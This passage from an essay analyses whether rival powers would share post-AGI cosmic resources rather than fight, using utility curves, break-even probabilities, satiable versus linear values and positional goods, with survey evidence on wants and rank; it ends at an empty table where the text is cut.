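The break-even chance is calculated for one power at a time, but peace requires both powers to prefer the same division to a fight. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse sets out a small model of the United States and China. Each now controls 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. He assumes that they agree on the odds and care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so both have logarithmic utility.

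He then works out each side's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that it values exactly as much as the gamble. If the United States has a probability $p$ of winning, its average utility from the gamble is $4p$, which is the utility of $10^{4p}$ units. At even odds, that comes to 100 units for each side. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much. Together they need only 200 of the 10,000 units to match the gamble, so they can divide the other 9,800 however they like. Any split that gives each side at least 1% of the total would suit both.

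As the odds become more lopsided, the surplus shrinks. It is about 60% of the total when one side has a 90% chance of winning, 37% at 95%, and 9% at 99%. An even split suits both sides as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance, which is the break-even chance for a share of one half, $\log_{10}5{,}000/4$. Above that, the stronger power still prefers some deals to a fight, but it wants more than half. At 99%, it insists on at least 91% of the total, and the weaker side would settle for 0.01%. In the model, there is therefore always a deal that both would accept, but it can be very unequal.

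The result depends heavily on the logarithm. Here are Moorhouse's figures for the winner and the loser with each of the other three curves used instead.

| Utility function | Certainty equivalent at even odds | An even split suits both if the chance of either winning is between |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5,000.5 units | never |
| Square root | 2,550 units | 30% and 70% |
| Logarithmic | 100 units | 8% and 92% |
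| Bounded | 2 units | 0.01% and 99.99% |

The two linear powers each value the gamble at its average, so each wants 5,000.5 units. Together they want 10,001, but there are only 10,000 to share. They therefore gain nothing from a deal unless fighting would destroy something.

With logarithmic utility, a larger total widens the range of odds at which both sides prefer an even split to a contest. If the winner took a trillion units, both would prefer the split until one side's chance of winning reached about 97%. The range is narrower if the winner leaves the loser a share. If the loser kept 0.1% of the total, a side would stop preferring the split once it had a 90% chance of winning, whatever the size of the total.

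All these figures assume that the deal holds. Suppose A believes that B will honour it only with probability $h$, and that A otherwise gets its fallback. A's break-even chance then drops from $p^*$ to $h\,p^*$. With an even split on the logarithmic curve, a 50% chance of betrayal lowers it from 0.92 to 0.46. Two powers with even odds of winning would then both prefer to race, even though the deal, if honoured, would give each of them fifty times the certainty equivalent of racing.

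### Whether great powers are averse to risk

The model assumes that great powers are risk-averse about resources, but this is hard to test. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, points out that the economic definition of risk aversion needs a goal measured in equal steps, so that the average payoff of a gamble can be calculated. Money and territory can be measured this way, but most decisions about war and alliances involve a bundle of aims that cannot. For example, there is no sense in which the step from losing a war to keeping the peace equals the step from keeping the peace to winning.

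The resources of space come in natural units, such as stars or watts, but whether someone counts as risk-averse can still depend on which unit is used. O'Neill imagines someone who invests $10,000 for ten years at an uncertain interest rate. The same choices can make this person risk-loving when the outcome is expressed as an interest rate and risk-averse when it is expressed as the final sum of money. Moorhouse's two powers are likewise risk-averse about units of resources but risk-neutral about the number of times their holdings double, because a logarithm gives every doubling the same value.

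The break-even chance avoids this problem. O'Neill calls it the critical probability, and a researcher can ask for it without measuring any goal. In a study he describes, psychologists asked college students how likely success as a musician would have to be before an imaginary woman named Karen should give up a safe career in medicine. In principle, one could ask a government how sure of victory it would have to be before it gave up a tenth of the galaxy. The answer would show whether that government was dangerous, but a researcher could not predict that answer by applying a curve to the number of stars.

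O'Neill also discusses a test of risk aversion that needs no units. Adapted to space, it would offer a government a choice between two coin flips. The first gives it both the Moon and Mars or neither, while the second gives it one of them and the coin decides which. The chance of getting each is the same in both flips, so a government that picks the second to be sure of getting something is risk-averse. This is close to the choice between sharing and fighting.

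The evidence about how states behave is mixed. In *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk*, Weitsman and Shambaugh (2002) found that democracies tend to be risk-averse whatever their strategic situation, and that states in transition from autocracy to democracy take more risks than states with stable governments. They used an indicator devised by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, which infers a state's attitude to risk from how little its policies expose it to attack. O'Neill had already criticised this method. A state may be safe through luck, or may have chosen those policies for other reasons.

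Leaders also differ in their attitudes to risk. According to prospect theory in psychology, people judge outcomes against a reference point, avoiding risks when they stand to gain and seeking them when they face a loss. A leader who regards half of space as a windfall might accept it gladly, while one who already thinks of all of it as his country's might fight to avoid "losing" half. *Who takes risks?* (1997) found that people vary more than the theory allows, with some especially willing to take risks for gains. It concluded that leaders' character matters as well as how they frame a conflict. A single leader willing to take such risks would be enough to upset an agreement that relied on everyone's caution.

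States may care about how much they have relative to their rivals, not about absolute amounts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models rival states as valuing their own capability minus a multiple of their opponent's, with no diminishing returns in either. The evidence does not justify assuming that every great power has a logarithmic utility curve, let alone a bounded one.

### Why the choice has to be a single step

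Even a power whose utility curve favors restraint may be tempted to seek a larger share if it can proceed in small steps. In the notes to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year and could double it to $200,000, then imagines offering the same person either $100 million or $200 million a year. A logarithmic utility function values the two doublings equally, but Drexler thinks most people would care far more about doubling their current income. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which someone views it, and that a fixed utility function cannot capture this over such a wide range of wealth.

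Drexler's argument about thousandfold growth depends on this point. On a logarithmic curve, having 90,000 slices instead of 50,000 is worth exactly as much as having 135 instead of 75, since both are 1.8 times as many. The extra 40,000 slices look unimportant only to someone who still has 50 and is comparing them with the much larger gain from reaching 50,000, which is why Drexler requires a single decision.

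But once A is used to having 50,000 slices, 90,000 may look as attractive as 90 did when it had 50. A might sincerely agree to an equal division beforehand and regret it later, so it would have to bind itself while it was still poor.

If resources grow in stages, the powers may never consider the total growth in a single decision. Growth by a factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings. A government that decides again at each doubling is always choosing between twice what it has now and a bit more than twice.

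Small steps also weaken the argument for restraint for actors whose utility functions never change. Suppose A can try to seize some of B's asteroids, which would increase A's holdings by 10% if it succeeded and reduce them by 10% if it failed. The break-even chance of success is 0.50 on the linear curve, 0.51 on the square root, 0.53 on the logarithmic and 0.55 on the bounded one. These figures are the same for rich and poor powers, and are close to one half because the stakes are small compared with what A already has. The bounded actor should therefore accept a 56% chance of gaining 10% at the risk of losing 10%, even though it would refuse a 99.9% chance of taking all 10,000 units if losing meant ruin.

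Seven small successes in a row would take A from half of everything to 97%. Strategists call this approach salami tactics because the aggressor takes one thin slice at a time, and no single slice seems worth a war.

The defender's best protection is the risk that a small fight will become a large one. Suppose that A has 5,000 units and is certain to win the asteroids unless the fight escalates into a catastrophe that leaves A with one unit. A linear actor would hold back if the chance of catastrophe were above 9%, a logarithmic actor if it were above 1.1%, and a bounded actor if it were above about one in 55,000. So a power with modest wants is still easy to deter from small grabs, but only if each grab carries some real risk of catastrophe, which means that every border incident must be dangerous.

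Expanding in steps also lets each side respond to the other. Forethought's paper describes an arrangement in which the two powers grow in proportion and each retaliates if the other grows too fast or tries to take more than its share. Cooperation can last if both can see what the other has, if no single move is decisive, and if both care enough about the future. The treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals worked in roughly this way, with satellites and inspectors to check compliance. But the technology for a decisive advantage might be easy to build in secret. A could then match B openly at every step while preparing one large attack, and by the time B noticed, A's chance of winning everything might already exceed its break-even chance.

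## Values that resources can satisfy and values they cannot

Whether a power would be content with a tenth of everything depends on what it wants the resources for. A government that wants comfortable lives for 300 million citizens could provide them with a small part of one solar system. One that wants as many happy people as possible to exist would run out of stars before it was satisfied, because every extra star could support more of them.

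### What the resources are for

Values are satiable if a limited quantity of resources can satisfy them almost completely. Examples include comfort, the preservation of Earth's forests, and the survival of a language. The quantity can be large. Someone who needs a billion galaxies to be content has satiable values, but a guaranteed 5% of ten billion galaxies would leave that person 500 million short.

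Values are linear if twice the resources are always twice as good, so that no amount is enough. Total utilitarianism, the moral theory that the best future is the one with the most total well-being, is usually linear because twice as many stars could support twice as many good lives.

Religious and national aims can be limited or open-ended. Believers who want to worship at one holy site need only that site, but those who want as many worshippers as possible could use every galaxy. Similarly, a state may want to regain one lost province or to control every star.

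The wish for a very long life is harder to classify. A mind needs energy for every year it runs, so 2,000 years take about twice as much as 1,000, and someone who always wants another year has nearly linear values. But a single life uses very little energy. The Sun gives off about $4\times10^{26}$ joules a second and a human body runs on roughly 100 watts, so one second of the Sun's output, if anyone could store it, would keep a body going for more than a hundred million billion years. People who only want to go on living would therefore have little reason to fight over stars, though those who also want vastly larger minds, or trillions of copies of themselves, might have plenty.

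Some values could grow faster than resources. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines an agent who values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent only a quarter of the value of all of it, so the agent would rather flip a coin for everything than accept a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

An expansionist actor would take more whenever it could, even if it felt entirely safe. The term describes an actor's behavior, which can't be predicted from its values alone. A total utilitarian may want the other side's galaxies but refuse to break a treaty to get them, because she thinks killing and lying are wrong or because she expects honest partners to get better deals over the next billion years. A government with satiable values, by contrast, may start a war over the one province it wants.

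Rivals can divide the universe with a linear actor that keeps its word, but a division with an expansionist lasts only until the expansionist is strong enough to ignore it. Rivals may not know in advance which kind of actor they face.

### How wealth changes which wants matter

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, begins with a hopeful argument about how people's desires change as they get richer. Self-interested desires usually weaken faster than the desire to do good, so anyone who cares even slightly about doing good should, once rich enough, spend almost everything on it.

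The essay agrees that if people decide deliberately how to use the resources of the cosmos, most of those resources will go to the wants that weaken most slowly as they are met. But those wants need not be generous. Somebody might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or build more and more shrines to himself. The essay's rough guess is that altruists would be ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. If 1% of all people were altruists, 90% of those with linear preferences would still want something else.

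A toy utility function in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) shows how completely the slowest want can take over. Without its third term, which is too small to matter here, the function is

$$u=\sqrt{x}+0.025\,y,$$

where $x$ is spending on basics such as food and shelter, and $y$ is spending on something the person can never have enough of, such as simulated copies of himself. The first dollars all go on basics. At $400, another dollar of basics adds 0.025, exactly as much as a dollar of copies, and from then on every dollar goes on copies. Someone with $400 buys no copies at all, someone with $10,000 spends 96% of it on them, and someone with $10 million spends 99.996%.

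The same change can make abundance weaken a power's case for restraint. Suppose the actor with bounded utility, which needed near-certainty of victory before it would gamble, also has a very weak linear want, so that its utility is $1-1/x+x/1{,}000{,}000$. Suppose too that it can count on a tenth of the total if it doesn't attack and would have one unit left after a defeat. Its break-even chance of victory is 99% with 10,000 units in all, 55% with a million, and 10% with a trillion, which is the same as for an actor that had linear values all along.

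This is a serious objection to the argument from abundance, because the linear want can be far too weak for anyone to notice while the power is poor. A government could sincerely believe that it wanted only security and comfort, then discover after getting both that it still wanted more.

The objection assumes that such a want exists and never fades. People today do not clearly behave as if they had one. According to Forethought's note on moral public goods, people who learn that certain charities achieve huge amounts of good per dollar very rarely change how they divide their spending between charity and themselves. They seem to set aside a fixed fraction for each. A person with logarithmic utility for each purpose would spend this way, and getting richer would not make their values linear.

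The spending of the very rich is ambiguous evidence too. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, by Forethought's figures. At a real return of 5%, that would bring in $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This is some evidence that great wealth doesn't make people generous. It is much weaker evidence that billionaires have insatiable wants, since the money they neither give away nor spend stays invested, and they may leave it there because they can't think of anything better to do with it.

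If the objection is right, the timing of the bargain matters. While people are still poor by cosmic standards, most of what they want takes few resources, and a modest share would provide it. Once they are very rich, they already have those things, and the only wants left to bargain over are those that don't diminish however much people have. Forethought's essay adds that reflection with the help of superintelligent AI might lead many more people to adopt linear views. So after a long reflection, powers that would have settled for a small share might not be satisfied by any share. That is a reason to agree on the division before the reflection begins, even if nobody acts on it until the reflection is over.

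### How much people say they want

Economists often assume that human wants are unlimited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, tested this on 7,860 people in 42 community samples. They asked each person to imagine an "absolutely ideal life" and choose the hypothetical lottery prize that would pay for it. The eight prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the last, and all had the same odds. They used a lottery so that people would not choose less money to avoid the long hours, risky investments or crimes it might take to get rich.

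In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Bain and Bongiorno counted anyone who chose the top prize as having unlimited wants. These people were a minority in every country, ranging from 8% to 39% of respondents. In *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life*, Bain (2022) reports a share of almost 40% in Indonesia and under 20% in the United Kingdom. He also reports that people with unlimited wants more often said they would use the money to help others, which fits the idea that generous desires weaken slowly as wealth grows.

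Some economists were unconvinced and cited work by the economist Richard Easterlin and colleagues, according to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie*. That work drew on a large American study that ran from 1975 to 1991. Bain and Bongiorno (2024) replied in *Are people's economic wants insatiable* that the earlier analyses had used highly selective subsets of the data. In the full set of 11,865 people, about a third reported no unfulfilled economic wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

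These surveys are good evidence that many people want a limited amount of what money can buy today. But the lottery offered nothing like an extra thousand years of healthy life, which future technology might make it possible to buy. People who were happy with $10 million might have answered differently if a billion could buy that.

Studies of how people feel at different incomes provide another kind of evidence. In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness stopped rising at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising well beyond that. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalysed Killingsworth's data to find out why the two findings differed. The data consisted of over 1.7 million ratings from 33,391 employed American adults, whose phones prompted them, typically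 three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt on a scale from "very bad" to "very good".

Average happiness rose steadily with the logarithm of income. For roughly the least happy fifth of people, it levelled off at about $100,000, while for the happiest 30% it rose faster above that income than below it. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, questioned the levelling off. The three researchers had taken the $100,000 threshold from the older study and compared people on either side of it. When Arslan instead estimated the shape of the curve from the data, he found no strong evidence that it flattened there, and he noted that the data are sparse above $200,000.

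The pattern looks more like the logarithmic curve than the bounded one, but the effect is small. A household on $250,000 scored about five points higher out of 100 than one on $15,000, or a little over one point for each doubling of income. If that continued through a thousandfold expansion, or ten doublings, it would add about 12 points. Nobody can check this, and the rise must end somewhere because the scale stops at 100. The study also compares people at different incomes rather than following people as they get richer.

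These findings are weak evidence of how great powers would behave. The respondents were choosing money for their own lives, and someone who needs only $10 million may still vote for a party that promises to claim the Moon. Private comfort for everyone does seem achievable. Giving $10 million to each of eight billion people would take $80 quadrillion, about 13 years' output of the $6 quadrillion economy that Bostrom and colleagues described. The surveys do not show how much a state would want for its security, prestige or ideology.

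Leaders also differ from most people. Bain and Bongiorno found that people with unlimited wants tended to value power, success and independence. People who value power are presumably more likely to seek high office, so the minority who took the $100 billion may be a better guide to heads of government than the majority. Company directors may be similar, and they have a further reason to keep expanding, since their job is to increase profits whether or not shareholders have unmet wants.

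### Whether expansion selects for expansionists

Even if most people and governments are satiable, the few that are not might end up with most of the resources. The best-known version of this worry is in Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, colonists send small ships, called seeds, from star to star. Each seed that survives founds a colony, which grows for a while and then launches its own seeds. Colonists differ in their values and are free to act on them. Nobody enforces ownership of empty stars, so whoever arrives first keeps what they find.

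Colonists who linger to enjoy a star fall behind those who leave sooner. After enough generations, only those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain remain at the frontier. They gain nothing they could enjoy by doing this. Each colony grows fast and puts its resources into launching seeds, but on average only one of those seeds survives to found another colony.

The model describes behaviour at the frontier, and most of the settled volume would eventually lie far behind it, so the model does not show that expansionists will come to own nearly everything. Hanson predicts that very few colonists would remain behind the frontier and that they would leave large amounts of resources unused. He also finds two cases in which colonists do better to wait until growth at home slows before launching. He suggests that the first settlers would not leave the Solar System during an economic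 acceleration if they already had the preferences that selection favours. The most single-minded expansionists might therefore have their own reason to wait.

Hanson quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who held the opposite view of selection. They thought aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves soon after inventing weapons capable of it, leaving the galaxy to peaceful ones. This is possible, but such self-destruction would select against recklessness more than against ambition, because a disciplined expansionist that avoided wars it might lose would also survive.

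Selection also needs many generations. In Hanson's model, each journey is short compared with the whole expansion, so faster colonists have many rounds in which to pull ahead. *Space races*, a study of how to settle the universe quickly, notes that a model of long-range settlement has only a few generations, so competition might lead to different strategies. If probes go straight from the Solar System to distant galaxies, the values of whoever launches them matter more than how evolution would later change those values.

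Coordination could prevent the selection. Hanson (2008) writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that which "personalities" win out depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If A and B agree before anyone launches on who owns which stars, speed no longer decides everything. But someone would have to enforce the agreement, and Hanson thinks ownership of empty stars would be especially hard to enforce against ships moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

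Slower forms of selection do not require a race. According to Forethought's essay, patient people save more, so they come to own a larger share of the world's wealth over time, and altruists may also choose to have more children. These trends would favour long-term values of every kind, including selfish and fanatical ones. But the big decisions about space may come before the trends have much effect.

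### The bargain between a satiable and a linear power

Forethought's essay describes a deal between two groups with different values. Group A has satiable values and wants a flourishing human civilisation, recognisably like today's but much better. Group B is total utilitarian. Under the deal, A gets the Milky Way and B gets all the other reachable galaxies. Each group gets a future very close to the best it could imagine, because B gives up only one of around ten billion reachable galaxies and A has no use for the ones it gives up.

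This bargain is much easier to reach than one between two satiable powers that both want the same solar system, or between two linear powers that both want everything. It works because A and B want different things, as in ordinary trade. The essay compares it with a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because nearly everyone who owns one would rather have his money.

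Powers can also trade when they differ over timing and risk. A may want resources soon, for people now alive, while B is willing to wait a billion years. A may want resources it is sure to get, while B will accept galaxies that aliens might already have occupied. Forethought's note on moral public goods predicts that, for reasons like these, people who value each extra resource less than the last will trade most of what they have to people with linear preferences. Linear actors could therefore end up with nearly everything without using force, and the people who sold to them would be content.

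After the deal, B would have ten billion times as many galaxies as A, and A would live in the Milky Way largely because B allowed it to. B would gain almost nothing by breaking its word, so even the slightest risk or scruple should deter it. If B has no scruples, A's safety depends on whether galaxies are easy to defend. A also has to be right about its own wants. If it later developed a linear want, one satisfied in proportion to the resources devoted to it, it would have given up the rest of the universe for too little.

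### When neither side can have enough

Two linear powers can still prefer a deal to a war, because war destroys things. Suppose A and B have even chances of winning and a war would destroy 10% of everything. Each can expect 45% of the original total from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than that. These divisions make up the bargaining range, which here runs from 45–55 to 55–45. If A had an 80% chance of winning, A would demand at least 72% and B at least 18%. Tomasik acknowledges that stronger parties get more in such bargains, even when that is unfair.

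These percentages are the same whether there are a hundred units to divide or a trillion, as long as war destroys the same fraction, so abundance gives a linear actor no additional reason for peace.

The bargaining range can be wider if the rivals' aims overlap. Tomasik imagines a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems despite the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who want to end that suffering even if it means eliminating most wild habitats. If they fight, each side has an even chance of total control, so each expects an outcome worth 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Under a compromise, the welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, choosing the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on. They could keep some members of every species and replace others with lifelike robots. If both sides rated this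 result at 60, both would prefer it to fighting.

A hybrid good serves two sets of values with the same resources. In an example from Forethought's essay, one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. Each could build its own society with half the resources, or together they could build one whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If that society were nearly perfect by both standards, each group would get almost twice as much of what it wanted.

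Two equal powers whose values are linear in resources could at most double what each gets by arranging matter to serve both their values. They would probably gain a lot less, because the arrangement that produces the most bliss per star is likely to be very particular, as is the one that produces the most wisdom, and a mixture might do badly at both. Similar values can reduce the gains further. For example, two religions that both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

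### Goods that everyone values a little

Linear powers may have more to gain from goods that they all value. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Forethought's note on moral public goods gives the example of a million people who own one galaxy each. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulated copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. Everyone prefers copies of themselves by a factor of a thousand.

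Suppose a million people each own one galaxy, and each values a galaxy of civilisations a thousandth as much as a galaxy of copies of himself. Acting separately, they all make copies. If they agree to build civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something he values a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better by his own standards than one galaxy of copies. Even very selfish people would vote for this agreement, provided they care about the shared good at all.

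The gain from an agreement depends on the number of participants, and there are only a few great powers. With two equal powers, an agreement only doubles the amount of the shared good that each gets for what it gives up. It therefore changes what a power does only if the power values the good at least half as much as its private projects, but no more than them. Below that range the power should refuse, and above it the power would have contributed anyway. With five powers, the lower limit is a fifth. This is much less promising than the example with a million people, unless each power divides its galaxies among its own citizens and they bargain too.

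Each person is also tempted to cheat, since he would like everyone else to build civilisations while he carries on making copies. Governments have usually solved this problem with taxes, so Forethought's note favours spreading power widely under one or a few governments that can tax. It finds voluntary contracts surprisingly weak. A contract that requires everyone to join collapses if one person refuses, and if only 90% of people need to join, each person can hope that others will sign instead.

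No one can tax two sovereign powers, but a contract that all parties must join is much less fragile when there are only two. If A says it will contribute only if B does, B can't benefit without contributing. The remaining difficulty is verifying that the other side contributes, which may require inspectors in many galaxies.

### How threats can undo the gains

Trade of this kind relies on each side caring about what the other does with its resources, and that concern also makes extortion possible. In an example from Forethought's essay, Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can promise to treat animals well if Bob gives her some of his resources, but she can also threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he does. If Bob gives in, those resources go to uses he doesn't value. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the world becomes far worse by his standards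 than if Alice had never existed.

Even a few such cases could do enormous damage. Suppose Bob thinks that resources spent on cruelty do a hundred times as much harm as the same resources spent on happiness do good. Cruelty that used up 1% of the universe would then outweigh happiness in the other 99%. Bob might lose heavily even if nobody ever carried out a threat, because people who refuse to threaten others can lose most of their resources to people who are willing to.

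The two Forethought pieces differ somewhat on how much threats matter. *Convergence and Compromise* says that threats could destroy most of the value of the future on many moral views. The later note says that cooperation might make it easier to threaten a whole group with something all its members dislike. It considers this unlikely to leave the group worse off overall by its own standards, with an exception for people who care more about preventing harm than about creating good.

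A power that cares only about its own territory is much harder to coerce with threats against what it values, since a rival would have to attack that territory. Powers with large moral ambitions are more exposed, because a rival can harm what they care about anywhere in the universe. A law against such threats would protect them, but Forethought's essay leaves open whether everyone would accept such a law and whether it would last. Without a world government, the powers would also have to enforce it against one another.

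## Status and relative power, which abundance cannot multiply

A power with more than it can use may still care how its holdings compare with a rival's, because it enjoys being ahead or because it fears what a richer rival could do to it. These motives are easy to confuse, since both make the power care about its share of the total as well as the amount it has. If the rival lost all ability to attack, a power that had wanted to lead only for safety would stop caring how much the rival owned, but one that wanted the status of being first would care as much as before.

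Growth does not help directly with either motive. When everything grows a thousandfold, the shares of two powers still add up to 100%.

### Goods that stay scarce

John Maynard Keynes, in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, divided human needs into absolute needs, such as food, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which they feel only when satisfying them lifts them above others. He predicted that growth could meet the absolute needs within about a hundred years if there were no major wars and no great increase in population. He wrote that the relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", because as the general level rises, people need more to stand above it.

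The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never clearly defined it. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, interprets Hirsch as meaning scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least for some years, unless quality falls. Some have physical limits, like natural landscapes and the paintings of dead masters. Others, such as status symbols, are scarce because people enjoy their scarcity, so making more ruins their appeal. A third group is spoiled by crowding, as when too many tourists find an undiscovered beach, even if the sand is as good as before.

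Many economists, following Robert Frank, now use "positional good" more narrowly, for goods whose value depends on having more or better ones than others have. The difference matters for peace because two religions may fight over a holy city, which is in fixed supply, without caring about rank. A medal for being the greatest power is positional in the narrow sense, because giving one to everybody would make it worthless.

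Hirsch described three things that can happen when too many people want something in fixed supply. They may crowd in and spoil it, as when each new suburb cuts the last one off from the countryside. They may bid against one another, and then the richest get it. Or they may have to meet more requirements to get it, as when employers ask for higher degrees because more applicants have the old ones. The extra years of study produce no extra jobs at the top, so applicants as a group put in more effort and end up worse off.

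Making everyone richer does not remove competition for goods in fixed supply. Suppose 1,000 families want the 100 houses on a lake, and the richest 100 buy them. If everyone becomes a thousand times richer, the same 100 families can still outbid the rest, and the houses may cost a thousand times as much. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of an automated economy that has one cheaply reproducible good and one in fixed supply. Lower production costs are not enough for abundance, because the supply of a good also has to exceed what people want once they are richer. Everyone might consume a great deal while the few people with the most purchasing power or the right initial property kept the fixed good for themselves. Abolishing money would change who had a claim to that good but would not increase its supply.

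### The mirage of abundance

Tyssedal's *The Mirage of Abundance: Why AI Cannot End Scarcity and Implications for AI Risk* (2026) extends the subject to AI. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a contrast to the hope that abundance will largely end conflict over scarce goods. Tyssedal's work on Hirsch supplies the steps for such an argument. Technology increases the output of ordinary goods, which are scarce only because people have not yet learned to make them more cheaply, but it cannot do the same for goods that have a physical or social limit. People who have plenty of everything else still want these limited goods, and to get them they must be richer or better qualified than others who want them. Growth therefore leaves a conflict of interest over who gets them, and may draw more attention to it.

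*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) likewise expects some things to remain scarce after advanced AI. Its examples include space on Earth, energy, raw materials and the *Mona Lisa*. Opening the Solar System would make energy and raw materials less scarce, since there is far more of both beyond Earth. Land on Earth would stay scarce, like the *Mona Lisa*, at least for people who want to live on this planet. For rival powers, the equivalents are a disputed island, the chair of a world body, or the honour of landing the first people on Mars, which access to more planets would not multiply.

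AI may be able to multiply more things than it seems. The economist Sir Roy Harrod, whose work Hirsch built on, called goods that only a minority could ever enjoy "oligarchic wealth". He included mansions and private parks because they took so many servants to run. Robots could run them for everybody, and space has room for a great many parks. Hirsch's idea also assumes no good substitute exists. If people came to like a perfect copy of a landscape as much as the original, the original would lose its importance. Even high office could multiply if people founded many independent settlements, since each would need its own president.

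However, if an office is attractive partly because of how many people it outranks, some ambitious politicians would not settle for one of those presidencies. Substitutes help least when a place matters because of its history, so a government that claims an island because its people once lived there will not accept a better island instead.

### How much people care about rank

The best-known attempt to measure the desire for rank is *Is More Always Better?* (1998), a survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway of 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. Respondents chose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In the first, they earned $50,000 a year and others earned $25,000. In the second, they earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. About half chose the first, accepting half the real income in order to earn more than others.

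Respondents cared about rank more for some things than for others. *Mea Culpa* (undated), a blog post that collects such findings, lists physical attractiveness and intelligence among the most positional items in the 1998 survey and holiday time as the least. It also reports that in Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 follow-up, people were more likely to choose relative advantage for public goods than for private ones, a result that bears more closely on states. Health and safety were among the goods for which people were least likely to choose relative advantage.

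People may also care more about being ahead when incomes are higher. In one published set of answers to the income question, 33% of people chose to earn $50,000 and be ahead of others. When the choice was between earning $200,000 while others earned $100,000 and earning $400,000 while others earned $800,000, 48% chose to be ahead. Keynes would have predicted this, since someone with $200,000 has already met most absolute needs. But this is only one comparison, and the incomes in it are far below the wealth that writers on AI have in mind.

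*Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) reports a 2022 survey in which 1,552 people in Germany answered a similar question. They could choose a world where they got €3,000 a month and others got €2,000, choose one where they got €4,000 and others got €6,000, or say they had no preference. Only 32.8% chose to be ahead, although this meant giving up a quarter of their income rather than half. For leisure, the share was 25.3%. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people wanted the relative advantage than the absolute one. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose being ahead on income, which suggests that the question measures concern for rank. People satisfied with their income may also have chosen rank more often, but this result was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis.

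A much larger American study found a weaker average effect. *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, some about school grades or car safety, with a total of 4,934 people. In the income experiments, each person made up to five choices between situations that differed in their own income, the average income and what others believed they earned. Because people may hide their vanity when asked directly, participants in one version won a bonus for predicting which option most people would pick. Their answers imply that people would on average give up 0.164% of their income, or $82 for somebody on $50,000, to make the average income 1% lower. They would give up 0.259% to have others believe that their own income was 1% higher.

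These averages combine opposite preferences, since some participants would pay to make other people richer. Bottan and colleagues estimated that the wish to be richer was at most 19.3% as strong as the wish to look richer. If governments were similar, a power could get much of the status it wanted from a spectacular telescope or a city on the Moon, without owning more of the universe than its rival. But a power that wants to impress people might also prefer its conquests to be visible.

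Some economists doubt that people care this much about rank. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* (undated) argues that survey answers depend on the survey's design and what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. *people barely care about relative income* (undated), a forum discussion, considers that people could raise their local rank by moving somewhere poorer. One commenter replies that people may compare themselves with their peers, whom they keep when they move. Bottan and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from earlier work, in which people were more likely to move to places with lower average incomes.

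Together, the studies make it likely that a substantial minority of people, but not everyone, will give up real wealth for rank. They provide little evidence about how much a government would risk for rank, because nobody surveyed had to choose between coming second and going to war.

### A model with a term for rank

Even a modest concern for rank changes the arithmetic of restraint. Suppose A has satiable values but also cares about its share of everything. Let its utility from $x$ units, out of a total of $R$, be

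$$U(x)=v(x)+a\,\frac{x}{R}.$$

The first term measures how well A's ordinary wants are met. It is zero at the fallback (what A has left after a failed attack) and rises towards a ceiling $V$. The second term measures rank, and $a$ is how much more A would value having everything than having nothing, apart from anything it could do with the resources.

As the total grows, a guaranteed share $s$ satisfies the ordinary wants almost completely and is worth nearly $V+as$. Winning everything is worth nearly $V+a$. The fallback is a fixed amount, so as a share of the total it shrinks to nothing. The break-even chance, above which A does better to attack, therefore tends to

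$$p^*\to\frac{V+as}{V+a}.$$

If a power has no concern for rank, $a$ is zero and the limit is 1, so it would attack only if it were certain of victory. Concern for rank lowers the limit, and no amount of growth can raise it. The table uses the bounded curve from the earlier arithmetic, $v(x)=1-1/x$, for which $V=1$. It assumes that A gets half of the total if it holds back and one unit if it loses.

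| Concern for rank | Total of 10 | Total of 10,000 | Total of a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
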